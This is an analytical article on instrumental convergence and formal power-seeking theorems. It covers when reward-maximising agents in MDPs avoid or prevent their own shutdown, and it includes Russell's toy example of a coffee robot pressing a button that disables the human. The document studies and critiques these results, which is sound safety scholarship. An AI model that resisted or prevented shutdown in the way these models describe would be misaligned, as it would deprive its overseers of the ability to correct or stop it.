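# Self-preservation in reward-maximising agents: when the terminal states of an environment make staying alive optimal

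## Agents, rewards and states that cannot be left

Self-preservation, in the study of artificial agents, means choosing actions that avoid or delay the agent's own shutdown. The term describes behaviour and does not imply fear or a wish to live. Since the late 2000s, researchers have asked whether to expect this behaviour in agents designed for a different goal, such as winning at chess or fetching coffee. Much of the formal work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. An agent that maximises reward will avoid shutdown when continuing to operate earns more reward than stopping. How often this happens depends on the reward, which situations the agent can reach, and which of those it can leave.

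### A small environment

A hypothetical robot starts at the entrance of a building, where an operator is about to switch it off. The robot can wait for the operator or go into the hall, which leads to the kitchen, the library and the garden. The kitchen and library doors lock behind it. The garden has no lock, so the robot can stay there indefinitely or take a path to the kitchen.

| State | Possible next states | Kind of state |
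|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Off, hall | The robot must move on |
| Hall | Kitchen, library, garden | The robot must move on |
| Off | Off | Terminal |
| Kitchen | Kitchen | Terminal |
| Library | Library | Terminal |
| Garden | Garden, kitchen | 1-cycle, but not terminal |

The building is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so how the robot reached the hall doesn't matter. In this example the result of every action is certain, but an MDP can also include chance, such as a hall door that sticks one time in ten.

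The last column uses the definitions from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). A state is a 1-cycle if at least one action is certain to lead straight back to it, and a terminal state if every action is. Every terminal state is therefore a 1-cycle, but the garden is a 1-cycle that is not terminal. Shutdown is usually modelled as a terminal state, because a machine that is off cannot turn itself back on.

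A reward function gives the robot a goal by assigning a number to each state, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. The off state has a number too, and once the robot is switched off, it collects that number at every step forever. The robot doesn't need to be running for this, because the number only measures how good a world with the robot off is under the reward function. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

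To compare policies, we add up the rewards from each, multiplying every reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Suppose the kitchen gives a reward of 1 per step, Off gives 0.6 and everything else gives 0. A robot that waits for the operator reaches Off after one step and collects 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + 0.6γ³ and so on, which sums to 0.6γ/(1 − γ). A robot that heads for the kitchen arrives one step later and collects γ²/(1 − γ). The kitchen is better exactly when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the totals are 0.6 for Off and 0.5 for the kitchen, so the optimal policy is to wait and be shut down. At γ = 0.9 they are 5.4 and 8.1, so the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown by going to the kitchen.

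As γ approaches 1, the steps along the way stop mattering and only the state where the robot ends up counts. A policy is average-optimal if it maximises long-run reward per step. By that standard the robot goes to the kitchen, because the kitchen gives 1 per step and Off gives 0.6. But if Off gave 1.2, the robot would wait for the operator at every discount rate, so shutdown is optimal under some reward functions.

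### Survival as a means to other ends

The informal argument for self-preservation is older than this formal treatment. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, considered a chess-playing robot. If someone turns off or destroys the robot, it plays no more games, so any action that allows this scores very low by the robot's own standard of value, and the robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, shortened the premise to "being turned off means that you play no chess". The paper behind the lecture, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), counts self-protection among several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

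The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more cautiously. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to survive, because in many scenarios it can do more for that goal if it is still around later. Bostrom notes that a designer may build an agent that places no value on its own survival for its own sake, but that such an agent would still value survival to some degree as a means, under a fairly wide range of conditions.

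Bostrom also noted that survival might matter less to software than to animals. If a program can copy itself or move to another machine, the end of one copy does little to hinder its goal, provided that something with the same goal carries on. Preserving the goal is then more basic than preserving any one copy. In the building, a robot may lose nothing by entering Off if an identical robot is already on its way to the kitchen.

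The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told *Vanity Fair* that a machine ordered to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". The remark reappears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), an archived Facebook thread. Russell went further than Bostrom and said that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve its existence. Taken literally, that is too strong, as the earlier example with a reward of 1.2 on Off shows. It holds for goals that a machine can serve only while it runs. The coffee example does not settle whether these are nearly all goals, or nearly all the goals that anyone would give a machine.

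### The dispute of 2019

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, on *Scientific American*'s blog network. They argued that natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, but that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve one, which leaves intelligence free to "serve whatever goals we set for it". They also argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, citing orangutans, which are largely solitary, and female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

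This does not answer the instrumental argument, because Bostrom had already granted that an artificial agent need not have a survival instinct, and the chess robot has none. Russell made the same point in the Facebook thread that followed. He described a toy MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button is then part of the optimal solution, although nobody has programmed in hatred, a desire for power or an instinct to survive.

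Russell gave no numbers, but an example makes his claim easier to judge. The errand takes ten steps and gives a single reward of 1 on delivery, and at each step the human switches the robot off with probability 1 in 100. Pressing the button takes one extra step, during which the human can still switch the robot off, and prevents it from being switched off afterwards. A robot that ignores the button delivers the coffee with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, while one that presses it first delivers with probability 0.99. Without discounting, pressing is optimal for any probability of switch-off above zero, however small. With discounting, the extra step reduces the value of the reward. At γ = 0.99, the button is worth pressing only if the probability of switch-off exceeds about 0.11 per cent a step. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if the agent does not discount or the button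 takes no time to press.

LeCun first answered that the instinct disappears once the coffee has arrived. That is correct in this MDP, because every action after delivery has zero value and the robot has no reason to resist the switch. If the robot were rewarded for each further cup, it would have a reason again. LeCun's main answer was that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguard terms, much as nobody builds cars without brakes. This also works in the toy case, where a penalty of 0.09 for pressing the button outweighs the gain in reliability of just under 0.086. LeCun added that designers could insert new terms when problems surfaced, that even a very intelligent machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built for the purpose could neutralise the first.

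Zador disputed Russell's assumptions about the environment rather than the reward. He questioned whether switching off the human would be optimal, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brought a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that ended the errand, the probability of delivery would fall to 0.891, and the robot would do better to leave the button alone. Russell replied that his claim was about the MDP as he had defined it, and that changing the MDP's numbers did not refute that claim. He also responded to Zador's remark that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with an impenetrable forcefield. A robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes Russell wanted to avoid, whether or not it harms anyone in the process.

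The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought the question was whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and the values they hold. Russell doubted that anyone could work out the right objective in advance and install it. He cited Facebook, which had set its systems to maximise clicks and later had to stop. LeCun thought the same episode showed that people do correct bad objectives. Near the end, he made another objection, which concerns actual systems more than MDPs. He said that engineers train these systems on an objective in advance, and the systems then carry out their task without using it again.

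Russell was right that self-preserving behaviour can arise in a simple reward-maximiser without any instinct for it. His one example proves that this can happen, but not that it usually does. The example used a single environment and a single reward function, and the result reversed when LeCun changed the reward and when Zador changed the transition probabilities. Anyone making a general claim has to specify which environments and what range of goals it covers. Turner and colleagues cite both the opinion piece and the thread among the doubts that their theory was meant to clarify.

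### Resources as a first route to generality

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was an earlier attempt at a general result. Its model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent picks an action for each region, and the resources it has allocated there determine which actions are available. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. When the agent halts, it scores the state of each region separately and adds up the scores. It follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

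They then ask what such an agent does in a region whose state does not affect its score, such as one where humans live. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in that region that yields new resources and replaces whatever it uses. If the proceeds would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, and the two plans do not compete for the same resources, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in the region. This still holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could add to or subtract from its score.

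Their illustration is a universe of bits. Burning a bit, whether 0 or 1, yields a unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered. Flipping a bit uses a unit. The agent's score is a weighted count of the 1s. If a region has zero weight and there are enough 0s worth flipping elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of the region's bits, or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0, so the region loses its original arrangement in this case too.

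The theorems are about acquiring resources, and self-preservation fits into them awkwardly. The model places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so the agent has no part of itself there to protect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent death "only crudely", by stipulating that the agent loses every action that has an effect when certain regions enter certain states. Their starting assumptions matter more for later work. Resources in the model can only widen the agent's choice of actions, and the theorem that makes acquiring them necessary applies only when the extra actions lead to a higher score. The theorems do not show how many goals meet this condition.

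Turner and colleagues dropped the assumption about resources. They start from a finite MDP like the building, with no resources marked out in advance, let the reward function over its states vary, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. In their view, the tendency to avoid shutdown follows from the structure of the environment, because shutdown is typically one terminal state among many and most reward functions favour ending in one of the others. A second view is that structure favours keeping choices open, not survival as such. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which studies agents with randomly selected desires, provides much of the groundwork for this view. The sceptical view is that counting reward functions reveals little about any actual agent, an objection Thorstad raises against the whole family of theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Even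 Tarsney (2025), who finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, warns in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim may predict little.

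## The structural case: counting terminal states

The simplest theorem about self-preservation relies on counting terminal states. It appears in the 2020 version of Turner and colleagues' paper and applies to an agent that values the distant future as much as the present. Such an agent does best by reaching the best state in which it can stay forever, so the result depends on how often shutdown is that state.

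In the building with the operator at the entrance, for example, the robot can settle in four places: Off, the kitchen, the library and the garden. If we pick each state's reward independently at random from the same distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. A farsighted robot therefore waits for the operator in one case out of four and goes into the hall in the other three. The rewards of the entrance and the hall make no difference in the long run.

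### The theorem and its proof

An ending is any 1-cycle that the agent can reach. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states, in which every non-dominated path finishes in a 1-cycle. A path is non-dominated if it is strictly better than all others for at least one reward function and discount rate, so these are the only paths worth considering. The theorem also assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution between 0 and 1.

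Let C be the set of all endings that the agent can reach from its starting state, and let C₁ be any part of that set. As γ approaches 1, the probability that the optimal path finishes in C₁ approaches

|C₁| / |C|,

the number of endings in C₁ divided by the number in C. A companion theorem follows by division. If one set has more than K times as many endings as another, for any K of at least 1, the optimal path is more than K times as likely to finish in it.

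The proof begins by showing that only the ending counts. Suppose a path takes ℓ steps to reach an ending with reward r. The agent collects some rewards on the way and then r at every step forever, which adds γ^ℓ r/(1 − γ) to the total. Multiplying every path's total by 1 − γ does not change which path is best, and it gives

(1 − γ) × (rewards on the way) + γ^ℓ r.

The rewards on the way add up to at most ℓ, so the first term shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. Meanwhile γ^ℓ rises to 1, and only r remains.

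So as the discount rate γ rises towards 1, the path to the best ending eventually overtakes every other path and stays ahead. A policy that is optimal at every γ between some threshold and 1 is called Blackwell-optimal. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) explains that every finite MDP has such a policy, and that every such policy is also average-optimal. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that the threshold exists because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times, and their order is fixed after the last crossing.

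The threshold depends on the reward function. In the earlier kitchen example it was 0.6, but it would be 0.99 if Off gave a reward of 0.99. No single discount rate is therefore high enough for every reward function, but the share of reward functions that need a higher one falls to zero as γ approaches 1. In large environments the threshold can be very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues report that, even in deterministic environments, 1/(1 − threshold) can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

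The rest of the proof uses symmetry. The endings' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so swapping the rewards of any two endings leaves every probability unchanged. Each ending therefore has the same chance of having the highest reward. Ties have probability zero because the distribution is continuous, so exactly one ending has the highest reward and the chances add up to 1. Each ending's chance is 1/|C|, and a set of |C₁| endings has a |C₁|/|C| chance of containing the one with the highest reward.

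A direct calculation gives the same answer. Let shutdown be one of n + 1 endings, and let F(x) be the probability that a draw is no higher than x. If shutdown's reward is x, the other n rewards are all lower with probability F(x)ⁿ. To average over x, write u for F(x), which is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution:

∫₀¹ uⁿ du = 1/(n + 1).

Shutdown is the best ending with probability 1/(n + 1) whatever the reward distribution, so a farsighted agent avoids it with probability n/(n + 1).

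When two paths lead to the same ending, only non-dominated paths count. From the hall, the robot can reach the kitchen directly or through the garden, but the detour is never the best plan. If the garden has the higher reward, the robot should stay there, and if the kitchen does, it should go straight to the kitchen. So a farsighted robot in the hall heads for the kitchen, the library and the garden with probability 1/3 each, even though only the garden leaves it a further choice.

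Optimal agents take the route to their best ending, which need not pass through the state with the most endings still available. Turner corrected an early reading of the theory on this point after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed the problem. The correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), appeared under Turner's forum name and uses the example of a school-leaver. College leads to two careers, while trade school leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open, and college only two. Yet if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three.

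### Candy, a grid and Tic-Tac-Toe

The standard illustration comes from *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the forum post that accompanied the paper. At the start, an agent can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it chooses on the next step between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are all terminal states. The agent can reach two of the three only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions when the agent is farsighted. If candy stood for shutdown, avoiding shutdown would be optimal for the same 2/3 of reward functions.

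This game is small enough to solve at every discount rate. Suppose each reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Taking the candy is optimal when its reward is at least

(1 − γ) × (reward of waiting) + γ × (the better of chocolate and hug).

A reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 exceeds a given number x in that range with probability 1 − x. On average, the waiting state's reward is 1/2 and the better of two uniform rewards is 2/3. The candy is therefore optimal with probability 1 − (1 − γ)/2 − 2γ/3, which simplifies to (3 − γ)/6, and waiting is optimal with probability (3 + γ)/6. If the agent ignores future rewards (γ = 0), each first move is optimal with probability 1/2. At γ = 0.9, waiting is optimal with probability 0.65, close to the limit of 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

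In the same game, waiting has a smaller advantage when rewards are discrete rather than continuous. Suppose a coin flip gives each state a reward of either 0 or 1, which makes ties common. If tied paths share the credit equally, Turner and colleagues calculate that the candy path gets 10/24 and each of the others 7/24. Waiting is still ahead, but with about 58 per cent instead of 67.

A larger example adapts a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has eleven squares, and the agent can stay on any of them. In the textbook version, the agent earns its reward by reaching one particular square, and its optimal policy avoids another, which can stand for shutdown. This result alone isn't general, because a different reward function would send the agent straight to the shutdown square. Turner and colleagues therefore count how many reward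 functions do so. The agent can also circle through several squares, but that earns the average of their rewards, which is never more than it would earn by staying on the best of them. Only the eleven squares therefore need to be compared. Shutdown is the best of them for 1/11 of reward functions, and avoiding it is optimal for the other 10/11.

The figure of 10/11 holds for any square in the grid as well as for shutdown, including the square that carried the reward in the textbook, because any single square is unlikely to be the best of eleven. Shutdown is harder to avoid safely because it is a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave. The agent can cross an ordinary square on its way to somewhere better and only has to avoid settling there, but it must never enter shutdown unless that is its best ending.

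The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown approaches 1 as the number of endings grows. It is 99 per cent with 100 endings and 99.9 per cent with 1,000. The calculation depends only on the number of endings, so showing that there are more than fifty is enough to establish that the probability that accepting shutdown is optimal is below 1/50.

The Tic-Tac-Toe example also comes from the forum post. The agent plays O against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and the final board stays in place forever. The rewards are random, so a lost board is as likely as a won one to have the highest reward. In one position the agent has six possible moves, five of which end the game at once, each with a different final board. The sixth prolongs the game and can lead to any of five other final boards. There are therefore ten possible final boards, so the move that prolongs the game is optimal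 with probability 50 per cent, and each of the other moves with probability 10 per cent.

The post describes this as a kind of "power preservation", which is fair if one compares individual moves. But the five moves that end the game are together optimal half the time, so finishing now is as likely to be optimal as playing on. The tendency to keep going depends on how many endings lie on each side of the choice. It is strong in the grid, where stopping leads to a single ending, and disappears in this Tic-Tac-Toe position, where there are five ways to stop.

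### From avoiding shutdown to preventing it

In the grid, the agent avoids shutdown by walking somewhere else. A designer may worry more about a machine that will be shut down immediately unless it acts to prevent it. Turner and colleagues argue that the same count applies. Suppose the agent will enter the shutdown square on the next step unless it first takes some preventive action, and that this action leaves the other ten squares within reach. There are still eleven terminal states. Doing nothing is optimal for the 1/11 of reward functions that rank shutdown highest, and prevention is optimal for the other 10/11, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

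The last clause follows from the first half of the proof. A complicated plan takes many steps, and the agent may receive no reward during them, but as γ approaches 1, only the reward in the final state matters. Suppose shutdown gives 0.8 per step, the best alternative gives 0.9, and preventing shutdown takes m steps with no reward. Prevention is optimal when γ^m × 0.9 is greater than 0.8, so γ must be above about 0.988 for a ten-step plan and about 0.9999 for a thousand-step plan. However long the plan is, some discount rate below 1 is high enough, so complexity doesn't matter in the limit, although it would matter a great deal to an agent with a fixed discount rate.

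Russell's coffee robot faced the same trade-off, but it had only one delivery to make. The agent in the theorem earns a reward at every step forever, so no finite delay can outweigh the benefit of reaching a better terminal state.

Prevention does not have to be certain to work, either. If it succeeds with probability p and failure only means the shutdown that was coming anyway, trying gives the farsighted agent an average of p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.8 per step, which is more than 0.8 for any p above zero. Trying is therefore optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions. This changes if failure leads to something the agent likes less than shutdown, such as the retaliation Zador had in mind, or if prevention removes some of the agent's possible endings. If prevention ruined nine of the ten remaining squares, it would leave one alternative to shutdown and be optimal for only half of reward functions.

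The argument covers any action that prevents shutdown, from locking a door to persuading the operator to wait, and it gives no reason to expect a harmful method over a harmless one. Turner and colleagues still conclude from it that optimal farsighted policies "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", so designers could not count on switching off a misbehaving agent. They also hold that the tendency appears in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. This claim goes beyond the theorem because it relies on their assumption that any reasonable model of the real world would contain a great many endings besides shutdown.

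### What the proof assumes

Turner's later forum post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, lists most of the conditions. The requirement that paths end in 1-cycles comes from the theorem, and the treatment of shutdown as a single state comes from its application.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and actions | Only finitely many paths compete, so one of them stays ahead once γ is high enough |
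| Every action has a certain result | Each path leads to one ending and not to a gamble between several |
| The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can observe the state | A fixed policy is enough to follow the best path |
| The agent's policy is optimal | The agent really does go to its best ending |
| γ approaches 1 | Delays and rewards on the way stop mattering |
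| Every non-dominated path finishes in a 1-cycle | The long-run reward of a path is the reward of one state |
| Rewards belong to states and stay the same over time | An ending gives the same reward at every step |
| All states draw their rewards from the same distribution | No ending has an advantage from the start |
| The draws are independent | Swapping two rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged |
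| The distribution is continuous | Ties have probability zero |
| Rewards are bounded | Rewards on the way cannot outweigh the ending |
| Shutdown is one terminal state | Shutdown counts as a single ending |

Some of these assumptions only simplify the argument, while others are necessary for the result. The count would still hold without a bound on rewards, since any finite reward on the way vanishes in the limit. According to Turner's post, the paper had also already been extended to environments with chance.

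The condition on 1-cycles excludes many familiar environments. Suppose an agent can either shut down or move back and forth forever between two rooms, without being able to stay in either. Its long-run reward is the average of two draws from the reward distribution if it keeps moving, and a single draw if it shuts down. If rewards are uniform, each option is best half the time. If high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a draw below x is x², shutdown is best about 53 per cent of the time. Which option is more often best therefore depends on the shape of the distribution, which did not affect the original calculation.

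Pac-Man has the same difficulty, because a living player mostly goes round in loops. Turner and colleagues first assume that a living player can only settle in 1-cycles. If staying alive is favoured under that assumption, it is still favoured when longer loops are allowed, because the extra options can only make it more likely that some way of staying alive is best. Death leads to one "game over" screen, while thousands of other endings are open only to a player who avoids the ghosts. Avoiding a ghost also keeps the "game over" ending available, because the player can still die later.

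This result depends on the assumption that the rewards are identically distributed. In the grid, suppose shutdown's reward is uniform between 0 and 2 while the other ten rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time, shutdown's reward is above 1 and exceeds all the others. The other half, each of the eleven rewards is equally likely to be the highest. Shutdown is then best with probability 1/2 + 1/22, or 6/11, so most reward functions favour it. Turner and colleagues concede that without the i.i.d. assumption they "could not prove much of interest", because a suitably chosen distribution can favour any action.

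The independence assumption matters just as much. If the other ten squares always shared one reward, they would amount to a single alternative, and shutdown would be best half the time. Real situations often look more like this than like eleven separate draws. Two futures that differ only in where a spoon lies are different states of an MDP, and the i.i.d. assumption makes their rewards independent. John Wentworth made a related objection in a review published with *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and Turner agreed with it. Wentworth argued that an MDP treats the state of the world as one object without parts, which makes it hard to express the idea that an agent cares about some parts of the world and ignores the rest.

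The number of endings also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same counting method then favours entering Dreamland.

The symmetry step works without the full i.i.d. assumption, as long as swapping the rewards of two terminal states leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the 2021 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues rebuilt the theory on symmetries of the environment.

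## The structural case: shuffling rewards instead of assuming a distribution

In 2021, Turner and colleagues presented a new version of their theory at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The new version doesn't require every state to draw its reward from the same distribution. They start with any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and compare the resulting reward functions. If the agent has other places to settle, shutdown is strictly best for at most half of these reward functions.

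### Orbits

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can make by shuffling its rewards among the states, including the original. In an earlier example, the robot in the building got a reward of 1 for the kitchen, 0.6 for Off and 0 for the other four states. The 1 can go to any of the six states and the 0.6 to any of the remaining five, so the orbit contains 30 reward functions.

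An average-optimal robot's choice depends only on the rewards in the four states where it can settle: Off, the kitchen, the library and the garden. Off is strictly the best of these in 7 of the 30 members. In five of the seven, Off has the 1, and in the other two, Off has the 0.6 and the 1 is on the entrance or the hall, where the robot cannot stay. In 2 more members, the entrance and the hall have the 1 and the 0.6 between them, so all four states tie at 0. In the remaining 21, at least one of the other three states has a higher reward than Off.

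Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. One option is at least as good as another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative, ignoring ties. In the robot's orbit, avoiding Off wins 21 to 7, but an even split would also have met the definition.

A probability distribution over reward functions has an orbit too. In the earlier grid example, shutdown was the best ending with probability 6/11 when its reward had a wider range than those of the other ten squares. That distribution's orbit has eleven members, one for each square that could have the wider range. In the other ten members, shutdown is best with probability only 1/22. Avoiding shutdown is therefore more likely than not to be optimal under most of the distributions in the orbit, although not under the original one. If the rewards are i.i.d., shuffling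 changes nothing and the orbit has a single member, so a result about most of the orbit is a result about that distribution.

The theory counts every reward function in an orbit equally and doesn't identify which one an actual agent has. Thorstad contrasts this counting with assigning credences to reward functions.

### Where average-optimal agents end up

Turner and colleagues analyse a small environment in which the agent first chooses between entering a left room, entering a right room and shutting down. Each room has an entry state, which the agent must leave at once, and two further states, A and B.

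| Branch | What the agent can do there forever |
|---|---|
| Left room | Stay in left A, or alternate between left A and left B. It cannot stay in left B |
| Right room | Stay in right A, stay in right B, or alternate between them |
| Shutdown | Stay in Off |

A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. Formally, it is the limit, as γ approaches 1, of (1 − γ) times the discounted number of visits to each state. An agent that stays in left A spends all its time there, while one that alternates in the left room spends half its time in each of its two states. A policy's long-run reward per step is the sum of each state's reward times its share.

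The table lists six recurrent state distributions. Alternating between the two states in the right room is dominated, because it is never strictly better than staying in the better one. Alternating in the left room is not dominated, because it is the only way to keep collecting the reward of left B.

We compare the rooms by checking whether one room's set of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of the other's. A set D contains a copy of a set D′ if exchanging certain pairs of states turns every member of D′ into a member of D. If we exchange left A with right A and left B with right B, staying in left A becomes staying in right A, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. The right room's set therefore contains a copy of the left room's, and the right room also lets the agent stay in right B.

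Theorem 6.13 takes any two sets D and D′ of recurrent state distributions available from the agent's starting state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- No state that appears in D or D′ also appears in a non-dominated recurrent state distribution outside them.

Then, for most reward functions, D contains an average-optimal choice at least as often as D′ does. If D also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse is false, so D has a strict majority in at least one orbit. The right room meets all these conditions, so most reward functions favour it over the left.

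The condition about shared states ensures that exchanging rewards between D and D′ does not change the value of anything else the agent could do. Otherwise, a third option might become the best and invalidate the comparison.

The theorem still requires finitely many states and actions, rewards assigned to states, and an agent that maximises average reward. It no longer requires rewards to be independent, identically distributed, continuous or bounded. It also allows chance in the environment and loops of any length.

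### The swap that proves the result for shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle. Suppose the agent can reach and stay in either of two 1-cycles, x and y, with certainty. For most reward functions, something other than staying in x is average-optimal at least as often as staying in x. If the agent can also settle in a third 1-cycle, the reverse is false.

The proof relies on swapping two rewards. Suppose Off is strictly better than every other way to settle. Swapping its reward with that of another available 1-cycle, such as right A, gives right A the higher reward of the two, so Off is no longer optimal. Right A is now the best 1-cycle, although a longer loop that passes through it may be better still. In either case, the agent settles somewhere other than Off.

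Repeating the exchange restores the original reward function, so the exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one. If Off is strictly best under one reward function in the orbit, that function therefore has its own partner in the orbit under which Off is not optimal. This means Off is strictly best under at most half of the reward functions in the orbit.

So far, nothing in the argument is specific to shutdown. Shutdown differs from other 1-cycles because, as in the grid, it is a terminal state. An agent whose best ending is elsewhere can pass through an ordinary 1-cycle on the way there, but it must avoid shutdown.

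The corollary extends the earlier Pac-Man result to rewards that are not i.i.d. Turner and colleagues treat death as a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the board, so dying to a nearby ghost is still only one of thousands of endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, although few resemble the game's own score. Turner explains in an interview on the AXRP podcast that swapping the ghost ending's reward with the reward for dying on level 53 turns a goal of dying to the ghost into a goal of staying alive.

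Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily favour staying alive. If the player also cannot keep a game going forever, every policy has the same long-run average reward, so dying now is as good as dying on level 53. Turner suggested studying agents with a discount rate slightly below 1, for which rewards before the end still count.

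### POWER

Turner and colleagues also connect these results to power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V\*(s, γ) be the highest total discounted reward that an agent can earn from state s under a reward function R. For a distribution D of bounded reward functions,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over D of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over infinitely many steps into an amount per step.

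Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In Off, the agent collects one fixed reward forever, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. From right A, it can spend every later step in the better of two states, which gives a POWER of 2/3. From left A, it can visit left B only every other step, and the POWER of left A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, between the values for Off and right A.

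These numbers depend on the reward distribution D. If D rewards only Off, then Off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use orbits again. At γ = 1, if the recurrent state distributions of state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones of state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions. One action counts as more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

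When an agent chooses between two branches that lead to separate sets of endings, and one set contains a copy of the other, the branch with the larger set tends to have more POWER and to be average-optimal. Staying alive is power-seeking in this sense.

In other environments, the state with more POWER can be the better choice less often, as in the earlier choice between college and trade school. The NeurIPS paper uses an environment with the same structure. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the state that leads to all three endings has a POWER of 3/4 and the state that leads to only two has a POWER of 2/3, but the second is more often the better choice.

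POWER also assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy. This leads to odd conclusions, such as that the reader has the power to win the lottery because one possible policy is to buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant based on the best policy that the agent knows. Their example has five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it learns to reach the other three terminal states, and to 5/6 with full knowledge of the environment.

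### A stricter symmetry that works at every discount rate

Theorem 6.13 and its corollary cover only average-optimal agents. Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate from 0 to 1, but it requires a much closer match between the options.

Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action b. For each action, we list every pattern of visits that the agent could go on to produce, including when it visits each state. If the list for a contains a copy of the list for b, then two results follow, each with a condition of its own:

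- For most reward functions, a is optimal at least as often as b. This requires that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, in s.
- For most distributions of bounded reward functions, a leads to at least as much POWER as b. This requires that the agent cannot return to s after taking b.

If *a* also allows a non-dominated pattern outside the copy, neither result holds in reverse for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

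In the three-branch environment, going right meets these conditions relative to going left, so most reward functions favour the right room at any discount rate. The proposition does not apply to going right versus shutting down, because no exchange of states turns one pattern into the other. The agent reaches Off after one step and can stay there, but it has to pass through the entry state before it can settle in the right room.

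A smaller case shows why timing matters. Suppose an agent can shut down at once or walk through a corridor to a single room, where it can stay. Of the four states (start, corridor, room and Off), three have a reward of 1 and one has 0. The orbit has four members:

| State with reward 0 | Best choice when γ is strictly between 0 and 1 | Best choice for an average-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Room | Room |
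| Room | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Corridor | Shutdown | Tie |
| Start | Tie | Tie |

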